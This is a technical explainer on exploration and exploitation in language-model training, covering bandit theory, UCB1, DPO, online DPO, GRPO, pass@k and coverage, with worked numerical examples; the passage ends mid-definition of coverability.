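# Exploration and exploitation in language model reasoning and preference optimisation

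## Bandits, language models and preference training

When a learner can find out what an option is worth only by trying it, each trial involves a choice between exploitation and exploration. Exploitation means repeating the option with the best record so far, while exploration means trying an option whose value is still poorly known, which may give a worse result now but may also reveal something better. The problem first arose in the design of medical trials and is now a central topic in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving rewards.

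The same problem arises when developers train large language models by trial and error. A model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, a program or a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring solutions more probable. Each round strengthens what already works, but it can't score solutions the model doesn't write. To correct this, researchers have borrowed from the theory of bandits, the simplest mathematical setting in which exploration matters.

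### The multi-armed bandit

A "one-armed bandit" is a slot machine. In the multi-armed version, a gambler faces several machines that look alike but pay out at different average rates. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) defines the problem with K machines, or arms, and T rounds. In each round, the algorithm picks one arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn independently from that arm's fixed distribution. It learns nothing about the other arms. Each choice therefore determines both the reward and the information the algorithm gets. The monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) attributes the problem's difficulty to this, because collecting informative data and earning high reward become "competing goals".

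The usual measure of success is regret, the expected reward lost by not playing the best arm every time:

$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm and $\mu(a_t)$ is the average reward of the arm played in round $t$. If arm A has an average reward of 0.6 and arm B has an average reward of 0.4, each pull of B adds 0.2 to the regret, regardless of the reward from that pull.

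An algorithm that always plays the arm with the best average so far can settle permanently on a worse arm. Suppose the better arm gives a reward of 0 on its first pull and the worse arm gives 1. The better arm's average then stays at 0 while the worse arm's stays above 0, so the algorithm never tries the better arm again. Picking a random arm in a fixed share of rounds fixes this, but Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) point out in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* that regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds because the random picks never stop.

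Their own rule, UCB1, explores where the data are thin. UCB stands for upper confidence bound. After trying each arm once, the algorithm gives every arm a score and plays the arm with the highest:

$$\text{score}(a) = \hat{\mu}(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n(a)}}$$

The first term is the arm's average reward so far. The second measures how far above that the true average could plausibly lie, and it shrinks as the arm is pulled more. Here $t$ is the total number of pulls and $n(a)$ is the number of pulls of arm $a$.

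Suppose that after 100 pulls, arm A has averaged 0.6 over 90 pulls and arm B has averaged 0.4 over 10. The bonus for A is $\sqrt{2 \ln 100 / 90}$, about 0.32, which gives a score of 0.92. The bonus for B is $\sqrt{2 \ln 100 / 10}$, about 0.96, which gives 1.36. The algorithm plays B despite its lower average because ten pulls are too few to rule out that B is better. If B keeps averaging 0.4, its score drops below A's after 25 more pulls and the algorithm returns to A.

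Auer and colleagues proved that the expected regret of this rule grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. For two arms whose averages differ by 0.2, their bound implies that the rule pulls the worse arm at most about 2,770 times on average in a million rounds. Picking an arm at random in a tenth of the rounds would result in about 50,000 pulls of the worse arm.

The rule is based on optimism, which means treating each poorly known option as if it were as good as the data allow, and then choosing the best. Either the chosen option turns out to be good, or the extra pulls show that it is not. An exploration bonus is any added term that produces this optimism, and most training methods that borrow from bandit theory are attempts to find a usable bonus for text.

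### A language model as a policy

In many bandit problems, the best arm depends on a context, such as what a news site knows about a visitor before it picks a headline. The goal is then to learn a policy, a rule that maps contexts to choices. A language model fits this description if the prompt $x$ is the context and the response $y$ is the choice. The policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to $y$ given $x$, and the model generates text by drawing one response from this distribution. In a reasoning task, $y$ is the whole reasoning path, including the final answer.

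No model stores a list of whole responses, though. It writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe this in reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt together with the text so far, and the action is the next token. Each new state is the old one with that token appended, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The reward is typically zero until the response is complete.

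The two descriptions give the same probabilities, but a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it can be small even when every token is likely. A response of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a probability of only 0.7 per cent. Small changes in token probabilities also compound. If training raises the probability of each token in a 500-token response from 0.50 to 0.51, the response becomes about 20,000 times as likely.

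### Learning from preference pairs

For many tasks nobody can write down a numerical reward, but a person can say which of two responses is better. Such a judgement yields a preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the winner. The standard way to connect these labels to rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response depends on the difference:

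$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_1)}}{e^{r(x, y_1)} + e^{r(x, y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a difference of 2 raises that to 88 per cent. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt does not change these probabilities, so the absolute level of a reward cannot be inferred from preferences.

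Given a reward, one could simply train the policy to maximise it. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, most often the model as it stood before this stage of training:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy writes. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over those responses of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the policy and the reference model agree and grows as they differ more. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy among responses on which the learned reward is accurate and stops it from collapsing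 onto a single high-reward answer.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses, with the reference model giving 90 per cent to one with reward 0 and 10 per cent to one with reward 1. The optimal policy raises the probability of the better response to 23 per cent when $\beta = 1$, and to 99.96 per cent when $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore allows large shifts, even towards responses that the reference model rarely writes. However, the formula describes only the optimal policy, and the model must still encounter the better response during training before it can learn from its reward.

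Nor can anyone compute the formula directly for real text, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets round this with some algebra. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

The awkward last term depends on the prompt and not on the response. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy, the reference model and the labelled pairs. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ it is:

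$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The logarithm $h(y)$ is positive when a response is now more likely than under the reference model, and negative when it is less likely.

In an example with two 500-token responses and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy initially equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. If training then makes every token of the preferred response 2 per cent more likely and every token of the rejected response 2 per cent less likely, the logarithms become about 9.9 and −10.1. Their difference times $\beta$ is 2, so the policy now implies an 88 per cent chance that a judge prefers $y_w$, and the loss falls to 0.13.

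Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by how wrongly the policy currently orders them. In the example the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12, so a pair that the policy already orders correctly has little further effect. The loss depends only on the difference between the logarithms, so it can also fall while both responses become less likely, provided the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor. The probability lost by both responses must then go to other text, which the pair gives no information about.

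Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO did at least as well as the established procedure, which fits a separate reward model and then runs reinforcement learning against it. DPO needs neither step, and many exploration methods start from it because it is simple.

### Online DPO

In its original form DPO is offline. Someone collects the pairs before training begins, often from a different model, and the policy never receives a judgement on anything it writes itself. Online DPO closes the circle:

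1. Draw a prompt and sample two responses from the current policy.
2. Ask a judge, either a person or another model, which response is better.
3. Add the labelled pair to the training data.
4. Update the policy with the DPO loss, and return to the first step.

Implementations differ in how they use old data and where they get the second response. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) updates the policy on each new pair without reusing earlier ones. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that refits the policy to all the pairs gathered so far.

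Guo and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model with a larger version as the judge. On a summarisation task, offline DPO improved at first and then dropped sharply at around 3,500 steps as it overfitted its fixed pairs, whereas online DPO kept improving. Human raters preferred the online model's summary in 64 per cent of comparisons and the offline model's in 8 per cent, with ties in the rest. This large gap cannot all be attributed to fresh sampling, because the offline runs learned from human labels and the online runs from the larger model's labels.

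Evidence from mathematics is cleaner on this point. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compared two versions of a simpler method, which samples solutions, discards those with wrong answers and trains on the rest. One version sampled from the starting model throughout, while the online version sampled from the current policy. They performed similarly early on, when the current policy was still close to the starting model, but the online version did clearly better later.

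Sampling from the current policy is still a limited form of exploration. It finds new responses only by chance, because nothing in the loop favours unfamiliar responses over familiar ones. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration. They prove that it can fail badly when the reference model gives good responses very little probability, and they add an optimism term to the DPO loss to address this.

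### Checkable answers and group-relative scores

Mathematics and programming allow a more direct signal than preferences. A program can compare a final answer with the known solution, or run submitted code against tests, and return 1 for success and 0 for failure. These signals, called verifiable rewards, require no judge or learned reward model, and they dominate current training for reasoning.

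The most common algorithm for using them is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced as a cheaper form of an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a second network, often as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect, and then reinforces whatever beats the prediction. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expectation. The score of response $i$, called its advantage, is

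$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the response receives this same advantage. Training then makes the tokens of above-average responses likelier and those of below-average responses less likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability far in a single update, and a KL penalty charges for distance from the reference model.

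With eight responses of which two are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one of the eight is correct, it scores 2.65, so GRPO reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. This helps exploration, but only after the model has sampled a correct response.

Now suppose all eight are wrong. Every reward is 0, so the mean, every numerator and the standard deviation are also 0. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) spells out. Every advantage is then exactly 0, and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. A group of eight correct answers contributes nothing either, because the scores are purely relative. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) connects this relative scoring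 to the large number of samples per prompt that practitioners usually use with GRPO.

Drawing more samples has limited benefit on hard problems. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 per question. At that group size, a policy that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will still produce an all-wrong group 53 per cent of the time, and one that solves it once in a thousand attempts will do so 94 per cent of the time. The original GRPO experiments were less affected by all-wrong groups because they scored responses with a learned reward model, whose graded scores are rarely identical. With a checker that returns only 0 or 1, the hardest problems supply the least training signal, although a new solution would be worth most on them.

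### Measuring success with pass@k

The obvious way to test a model on such problems is to take one answer to each and count the correct ones. Pass@k generalises this to the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, pass@k for that problem is $1 - (1-p)^k$.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the measure its standard form when they tested Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. Since $p$ is unknown, they drew $n = 200$ samples per problem, counted the number $c$ that passed the tests, and computed

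$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all selections of $k$ samples that contain no correct one. With one correct sample in 200, half of all selections of 100 include it, so the estimate of pass@100 is 0.5. Putting the observed rate of 1 in 200 into the simpler formula would give 0.39, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. Their estimator assumes that the samples are independent draws from the model, and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns evaluators not to overlook this assumption.

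Large values of $k$ change which problems matter. Three of the Codex test problems had single-attempt success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The model will almost certainly fail the third problem in one attempt, but it has a 72 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. With that many attempts it is almost certain to solve both of the other problems, so they no longer differ measurably.

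The ranking of two models can therefore depend on $k$. On a test of ten problems, one model might solve six every time and the other four never, so it scores 60 per cent at every $k$. A more erratic model might solve the same six half the time and the remaining four once in fifty attempts. Its pass@1 is only 31 per cent, but it overtakes the first model at five samples and reaches nearly 100 per cent at 256. Raising $k$ from 1 to 256 shifts the metric from rewarding reliability to rewarding some chance of success on every problem, however small.

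Even a single model's scores on these two measures depend on the sampling temperature. A higher temperature makes token choices more random. For one Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because the extra variety makes each attempt less accurate and helps only when there are many attempts. A rise in pass@256 may therefore come from greater variety alone, without any single answer becoming more likely to be right. Such a rise doesn't help someone who wants one answer and has no checker to pick the correct sample out of 256.

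## Treating reasoning paths as the arms of a bandit

A reasoning path can be treated as a bandit arm because a checker or judge usually evaluates the response only once, as a whole, after the model has finished it. Writing a 2,000-token solution is then like pulling one arm, with the prompt as the context and correctness or preference as the reward.

Treating a whole sequence of actions as a single arm would lose important information in many reinforcement learning problems, because actions have uncertain effects. A robot that takes a step may slip, so it has to learn what its actions do as well as which ones earn reward. But when a language model picks a token, it just appends that token to the text. *REBEL* (2024), which introduces a training method based on differences in reward, points out that the sequence of actions fixes every state along the way, so the whole sequence can count as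 a single arm. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the main appeal of the bandit view is that the learner has no dynamics to explore. Preference training fits a variant called the duelling bandit, in which the learner pulls two arms and sees only which one is preferred.

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that common training for reasoning is already a bandit problem. GRPO scores all the tokens in a response alike, without trying to identify which step earned the reward, so the whole response can be treated as a single arm. Under these assumptions, they reduce the GRPO update to a form of supervised fine-tuning in which the model samples solutions, a checker marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This simpler procedure performed about as well as GRPO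 on school mathematics problems and on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. The equivalence is approximate because the derivation drops the KL penalty and sets clipping aside, but it still suggests that much of GRPO's value comes from which paths the model samples.

### Choices inside a path

The finer version of the analogy treats each token as a choice in a deterministic decision process. The possible responses form a tree with the prompt at its root, and each response is one route from the root to a leaf. A learner can therefore share information between responses, whereas a bandit with unrelated arms would have to learn about each one separately. For example, two successful solutions that open with the same substitution pass through the same node, so both can count in favour of that step.

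Some theoretical work uses this extra structure. Xie and colleagues prove their guarantees for general deterministic decision processes, of which the bandit is the single-step case. Some search methods also apply a bandit rule at each branch of a tree of reasoning steps.

But the tree is no easier to cover. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of states at roughly $V^L$ for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a length of $L$. With 100,000 tokens and a length of 100, that is $10^{500}$. Each state also contains all the text before it, so no response visits the same state twice. Counting visits within a response is therefore useful only if some states are treated as the same, and Wang and colleagues group them by their last few tokens.

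### More arms than anyone can try

UCB1 begins by trying every arm once. A problem whose solution can go one of two ways at each of 20 points has over a million paths, so this opening phase would never end in practice.

*Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) studies this difficulty in a simple case with $K$ arms, each with a fixed reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and no noise. After $t$ tries, the chance that any algorithm has tried the best arm is at most $t/K$, which is 0.1 per cent for a thousand tries among a million arms. Thompson sampling, a popular rule that picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one, does badly here because some untried arm is almost certainly better than everything tried so far. The rule therefore keeps trying new arms and rarely repeats a good one.

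The proposed remedy is to settle for the first arm whose reward is within some margin $\epsilon$ of the maximum. This takes about $1/\epsilon$ tries, regardless of the number of arms. If each round counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, Thompson sampling's total regret approaches 50 as the number of arms grows, while the settling rule can keep it to 10 or less.

Reasoning tasks with checkable answers suit this approach because any correct path earns the full reward, so there is no need to find the best one. The number of tries needed depends on how often a sampled path is correct. If one in a hundred is correct, the first success takes a hundred tries on average, whether the model could write a thousand paths or $10^{500}$. A large number of possible paths becomes a problem again when correct ones are very rare.

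A gambler using UCB1 can score every machine and play the one with the highest score, but $10^{500}$ reasoning paths are too many to score, and a language model ordinarily produces a path by sampling from its policy. An exploration bonus therefore usually has to act indirectly, as part of the reward or the training loss, by shifting the policy towards paths worth trying.

### What one failure proves

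UCB1 includes a bonus because rewards are noisy and a few bad results may be bad luck. But a mathematics checker returns the same result for the same answer every time. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, observe that a single failure is therefore enough to determine that answer's value. If training on one question had no effect on the others, the policy should never try that answer again.

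UCB1 returns to answers that have already failed. Suppose after 100 pulls one answer has succeeded on all 90 of its tries, and another has failed on its only try. The successful answer scores 1.32 and the failed one 3.03, so UCB1 tries the failed answer again. That answer must fail five more times before its score drops below the successful one's. Song and colleagues suspect that such repeat visits explain why a plain count-based bonus helped their models on training questions but not reliably on new ones.

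A different classical problem fits exact rewards better. In Pandora's box, each box holds a reward and costs $c$ to open, and one look reveals the contents. If all boxes have the same known distribution of rewards $v$, the best rule is to stop at the first reward that reaches a threshold $\tau$, where

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, v - \tau)\big] = c$$

At that threshold, the expected gain from opening one more box equals $c$. For a checker that returns 0 or 1 and a model that succeeds with probability $p$, the rule is to keep sampling until an answer is correct if $c < p$, and not to start if $c > p$.

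Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, used this idea to decide when to stop sampling from a trained model. With learned reward models scoring the outputs, their method matched the quality of drawing a fixed number of samples while using 15 to 35 per cent fewer generations. They kept a UCB-style bound because the distribution of rewards is unknown, even though each reward is observed exactly. The Pandora's box model fits training less well, because every update changes what the unopened boxes contain.

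Some rewards are also noisy. Preference labels are random under the Bradley-Terry model, so losing one comparison is only weak evidence that a response is worse. Software tests can also accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones, as Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Rate or Fate?*. They summarise a checker by the share of correct solutions it accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. In their model of GRPO, training makes wrong solutions less likely whenever this difference is positive, and noise mainly slows the process. If the difference is negative, training makes wrong solutions more likely. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards, the effect of training reversed at a difference of zero, as predicted.

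Even so, repeated trials cannot always average out such errors. A faulty program that passes an incomplete set of tests once will normally pass them again.

### Arms that move together

Pulling one arm of a standard bandit doesn't affect the others, but a language model produces every reasoning path with the same weights, so an update on one path changes the probability of many others.

Some of this happens even when each arm has its own adjustable weight, because probabilities must sum to one. Rad and colleagues group a model's solutions into a few "reasoning modes", the standard ways of tackling a problem, and treat each mode as an arm. If $y_i$ is the share of the correct probability that belongs to mode $i$, then under GRPO with an informative checker it changes at a rate proportional to

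$$y_i \Big( y_i - \sum_j y_j^2 \Big)$$

A mode's share of the probability grows only if it exceeds the sum of all the modes' squared shares. With three correct modes at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that sum is 0.38, so only the largest mode grows, even though all three earn the same reward. In the model, it eventually has all the probability.

In *LAD*, Li and Li (2026) tested a similar effect on a small problem with 50 arms and three separate groups of good ones. GRPO put nearly all its probability on a single arm. Their method, which trains the policy to match a distribution computed from the advantages, kept probability on all three groups. The KL penalty they used with GRPO gave both methods the same theoretical optimum, so the collapse came from the training process rather than the objective.

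In real models, the paths are linked more strongly because they share text. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses per question and kept the questions that had both right and wrong responses. For each question, they started from the same weights, made one GRPO update and measured how the probability of the correct responses changed. On many questions it barely rose, and for one 1.5-billion-parameter model it fell on a significant portion of the questions. Removing the penalty on wrong responses often made the gain several times larger.

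The smallest gains came where the wrong responses were nearly right, because penalising a whole response also penalises the good steps in it. The penalties still helped overall, as a full training run without them ended with average performance 1.3 per cent lower.

The links also extend across questions. *ReSI-Math* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that learned problems one at a time. Retraining it on an earlier problem raised its success on that problem from 11 in 16 to 16 in 16, but cut its success on a related group of problems from 64 in 64 to 23 in 64. This is a single, severe case, but other papers report similar effects. *POPE* (2026) reports that adding an unrelated easy problem stalled progress on a hard one, and *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) finds that learning some problems can make correct solutions to others less likely.

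A bandit algorithm's records can therefore be accurate but misleading. A path that once succeeded still has the same value, but the model may no longer be likely to write it. The links between paths could also help, since the model might learn about thousands of similar paths from one trial.

### Many paths, few answers

Song and colleagues base a bandit model on that possibility. A language model can write an enormous number of solutions to a mathematics question, but the researchers found that even many samples gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average.

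Their outcome-based bandit has $K$ arms, which stand for reasoning paths, and $m$ outcomes, which stand for final answers, with $m$ much smaller than $K$. A function $\phi$ assigns each path to its answer, and the expected reward depends on the answer alone:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid a] = \mu(\phi(a))$$

The learner sees a path's answer only after trying the path. Since only $m$ different values are possible, one might hope for regret that depends on $m$ and not on $K$.

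Their first theorem rules this out in general. Let $s^*$ be the number of paths that lead to the best answer, and $\Delta$ the gap in average reward between that answer and the rest. For any algorithm, some arrangement of the paths gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \ge c \, \Delta \min\left(T, \frac{K}{s^*}\right)$$

where $c$ is a fixed constant. If only a handful of paths lead to the best answer, the regret is of order $\min(T, K)$, as bad as if the answers had never been grouped. The proof scatters the best paths at random among all the others. Until the learner hits one, each try costs $\Delta$ on average and reveals only that this path was not one of them. Knowing that the list of answers is short does not help to locate the missing one.

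With $K = 1{,}000{,}000$ paths, $m = 50$ answers, a single correct path and an exact checker, a learner that never repeats a path has a 10 per cent chance of finding the correct one in 100,000 tries. On average it wastes about 95,000 of those tries.

The second theorem adds an assumption that the researchers call strong generalisation. Once the learner has seen an answer, it knows every path that leads there and can choose or avoid them all. Each fresh try must then turn up a new answer, so the learner needs at most $m$ tries to discover the full list. After that it runs UCB on one representative path per answer, and its regret satisfies

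$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le O\big(\sqrt{m T \log T}\big)$$

In the example, with $T = 100{,}000$, the expression inside the $O$ is about 7,600. With a million separate arms, the same formula gives a bound of over a million, which is useless because it exceeds the largest possible regret.

With an exact checker, even 7,600 is far too pessimistic, because the learner would try at most 49 wrong answers before finding the right one and would make no errors after that. The square-root term comes from noise, which exact checking removes.

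The bound is also uninformative for short runs. A run that samples eight responses per question over 25 passes through its data makes 200 tries per question. The formula gives a bound of about 230, but the most a learner could lose is 200. The theorem is better evidence about how the difficulty grows than about what any particular run will achieve.

### How plausible the assumption is

The assumption that learning carries over between paths is necessary only when the correct answer is rare. If the million paths divided evenly, with 20,000 for each answer, random sampling would find all 50 answers in about 225 tries. The learner could then keep one path for each answer, and Song and colleagues prove the same $\sqrt{mT \log T}$ rate for this case. For a language model, a rare answer is one with low probability under the policy, since the model does not sample its paths evenly.

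An update on one solution is likely to affect others, because many solutions with the same answer differ only in wording or in the order of their steps. The reasoning modes of Rad and colleagues are based on a similar idea.

But paths resemble each other because of their steps, and the final answer is only a rough guide to those. A solution with a sign error in its last line shares almost all its steps with a correct solution but ends in a different answer, while an algebraic and a geometric solution may share little except the answer. This matters because Deng and colleagues found that penalising a near miss can hold back the similar correct path. Avoiding an answer is harder still, because the answer comes at the end and the model would have to recognise from the early steps which answer a path will reach.

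Song and colleagues call strong generalisation idealised, and also consider a softer version in which seeing an answer rules out only a fraction of the paths to it. Suppose 100 of the million paths are correct. A random search with nothing ruled out takes about 10,000 tries. If the learner has seen every wrong answer and ruled out 90 per cent of the paths to each, about 100,000 paths remain and the search takes roughly another 1,000 tries. Ruling out 99 per cent reduces that to about 100. Partial generalisation shortens the search a great deal, but the number of tries still depends on the number of paths.

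Their formal bound for the softer version is too low because it treats all the exclusions as complete before the search begins. With 50 equally common answers and full exclusion, the bound gives an average of one try to find the best answer, but the true average is 25.5.

The argument also requires the number of distinct answers to be small. This holds for questions with a numerical solution, but almost every proof or long program is a different outcome, so $m$ is close to $K$ and grouping by outcome gains nothing. Even when there are few answers, the bandit model assigns the same value to a sound derivation and a lucky guess that ends in the same number.

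### Exploring across training and within a batch

An ideal bandit algorithm keeps regret low by finding the best arm and playing it from then on. That suits a user who wants a single reliable answer, but a user who can check 32 attempts at a hard problem is better off if the attempts differ, and regret doesn't measure that benefit.

Song and colleagues therefore separate two aims. Historical exploration means trying answers the model has rarely given during training. Batch exploration means giving different answers within one set of samples, even if the model has often given those answers before.

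A model can vary its answers across rounds without varying them within a batch, and vice versa. Suppose it draws four samples per round on a question it cannot solve. It could give answer A four times in the first round, B four times in the second, and so on. After 20 rounds it would have tried 20 answers, but only one in each batch. Alternatively, it could give A, B, C and D in every round. Each batch would then be as varied as possible, but the model would learn nothing new after the first round.

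In their experiments the two aims tended to support each other, although nothing guarantees this. They need different tests because historical exploration should increase the number of training questions that the model solves at least once, while batch exploration should increase the finished model's pass@k at large $k$.

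## Why ordinary sampling can miss good answers

Historical and batch exploration both depend on the model sometimes writing an unfamiliar answer. In online DPO and GRPO, such an answer appears only by chance, through ordinary sampling from the current policy. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration, and they constructed a case with only two possible responses to show how long it can fail.

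### An example with two responses

The better response has a reward of 1 and the worse one a reward of 1/2. The reference model gives the better response a probability of $\varepsilon = e^{-1/(8\beta)}$, which is about 1 in 518 when $\beta = 0.02$. Online DPO therefore draws the worse response twice in almost every round.

When the two responses in a pair are identical, the two logarithms in the DPO loss cancel, so the loss is $-\log 0.5$ for every policy and its gradient is zero. The policy stays at the reference model, and the odds of sampling the better response are the same in the next round. After $1/(2\varepsilon)$ rounds, there is still about a 37 per cent chance that the better response has never appeared.

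Their Proposition 2.1 turns this into a general statement. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a reference model for which, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces over

$$T \le \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds scores at least 1/8 below the optimum on the KL-penalised objective. The limit is about 259 rounds at $\beta = 0.02$ and about 134,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. The figure of 1/8 is conservative. At $\beta = 0.02$ the optimal policy scores about 0.875 and the reference model about 0.50.

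The exponential arises because the proof uses a different reference model for each $\beta$, making the better response rarer as $\beta$ shrinks. A small $\beta$ does not itself slow learning. If the reference model's probability of writing the better response stayed at 1 in 518, the average wait would be about 259 rounds at any $\beta$. A small $\beta$ matters because it allows the optimal policy to put nearly all its probability on a response that the reference model hardly ever writes. At $\beta = 1$, the KL penalty for doing so would outweigh the gain in reward.

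The example is artificial in other ways. The learner has only two candidate policies, the reference model and the optimal policy, and in the proof it can stay with the reference model whenever the data favour neither. A learner that tried the other policy once would find the better response almost immediately. There is only one prompt, so the learner can't use anything learned from other prompts. In their experiments, Xie and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$, which is outside the proposition's range. At that value, the formula would give fewer than two rounds. The proposition proves that passive exploration can fail badly, but not that it usually does.

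Ordinary sampling can be provably efficient when $\beta$ is large. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, studied a learner that draws one response from its current best policy and one from the reference model, with no optimism. Its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The proof relies on rewards being between 0 and 1, which prevents the optimal policy from changing any response's probability under the reference model by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. But the same factor multiplies the regret bound. It is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ at $\beta = 0.02$, so the guarantee is useful only when the policy has to stay close to the reference model.

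### The same problem with a checker

Suppose the correct paths to a mathematics question have a combined probability of 0.001. The chance that a group of eight samples contains a correct path is $1 - 0.999^8$, or about 0.8 per cent, and in the other groups the reward gives GRPO no training signal. It takes 125 groups on average to sample the first correct path. A training run that passes through its questions 25 times has an 82 per cent chance of never sampling a correct path to this question.

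Changing the training objective may not help if the model never succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find paths through star-shaped graphs with ten branches of ten nodes. They tried ordinary reinforcement learning, two methods that score intermediate steps, and an objective that encourages varied samples, and all ended with no successes. They then mixed in smaller graphs, with five branches of five nodes, which the model could already sometimes solve. This let the model learn the original task with no change to the algorithm.

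### Coverage and coverability

How long passive exploration takes depends on how the desired policy compares with the starting model. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this with a coverage coefficient:

$$C(\pi^*) = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy under the KL penalty. A small coefficient means good coverage, because the reference model gives reasonable probability to whatever the optimal policy would write. The coefficient is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the reference model to get a good one. In the two-response example, it is 518 at $\beta = 0.02$.

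Coverage comes largely from pre-training. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that coverage predicts the success of later training better than the usual pre-training loss does, and that learning to predict the next token improves coverage as a side effect.

Coverability replaces the reference model with the best possible sampling distribution $\mu$. For a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, it is

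$$C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi) = \min_{\mu} \; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

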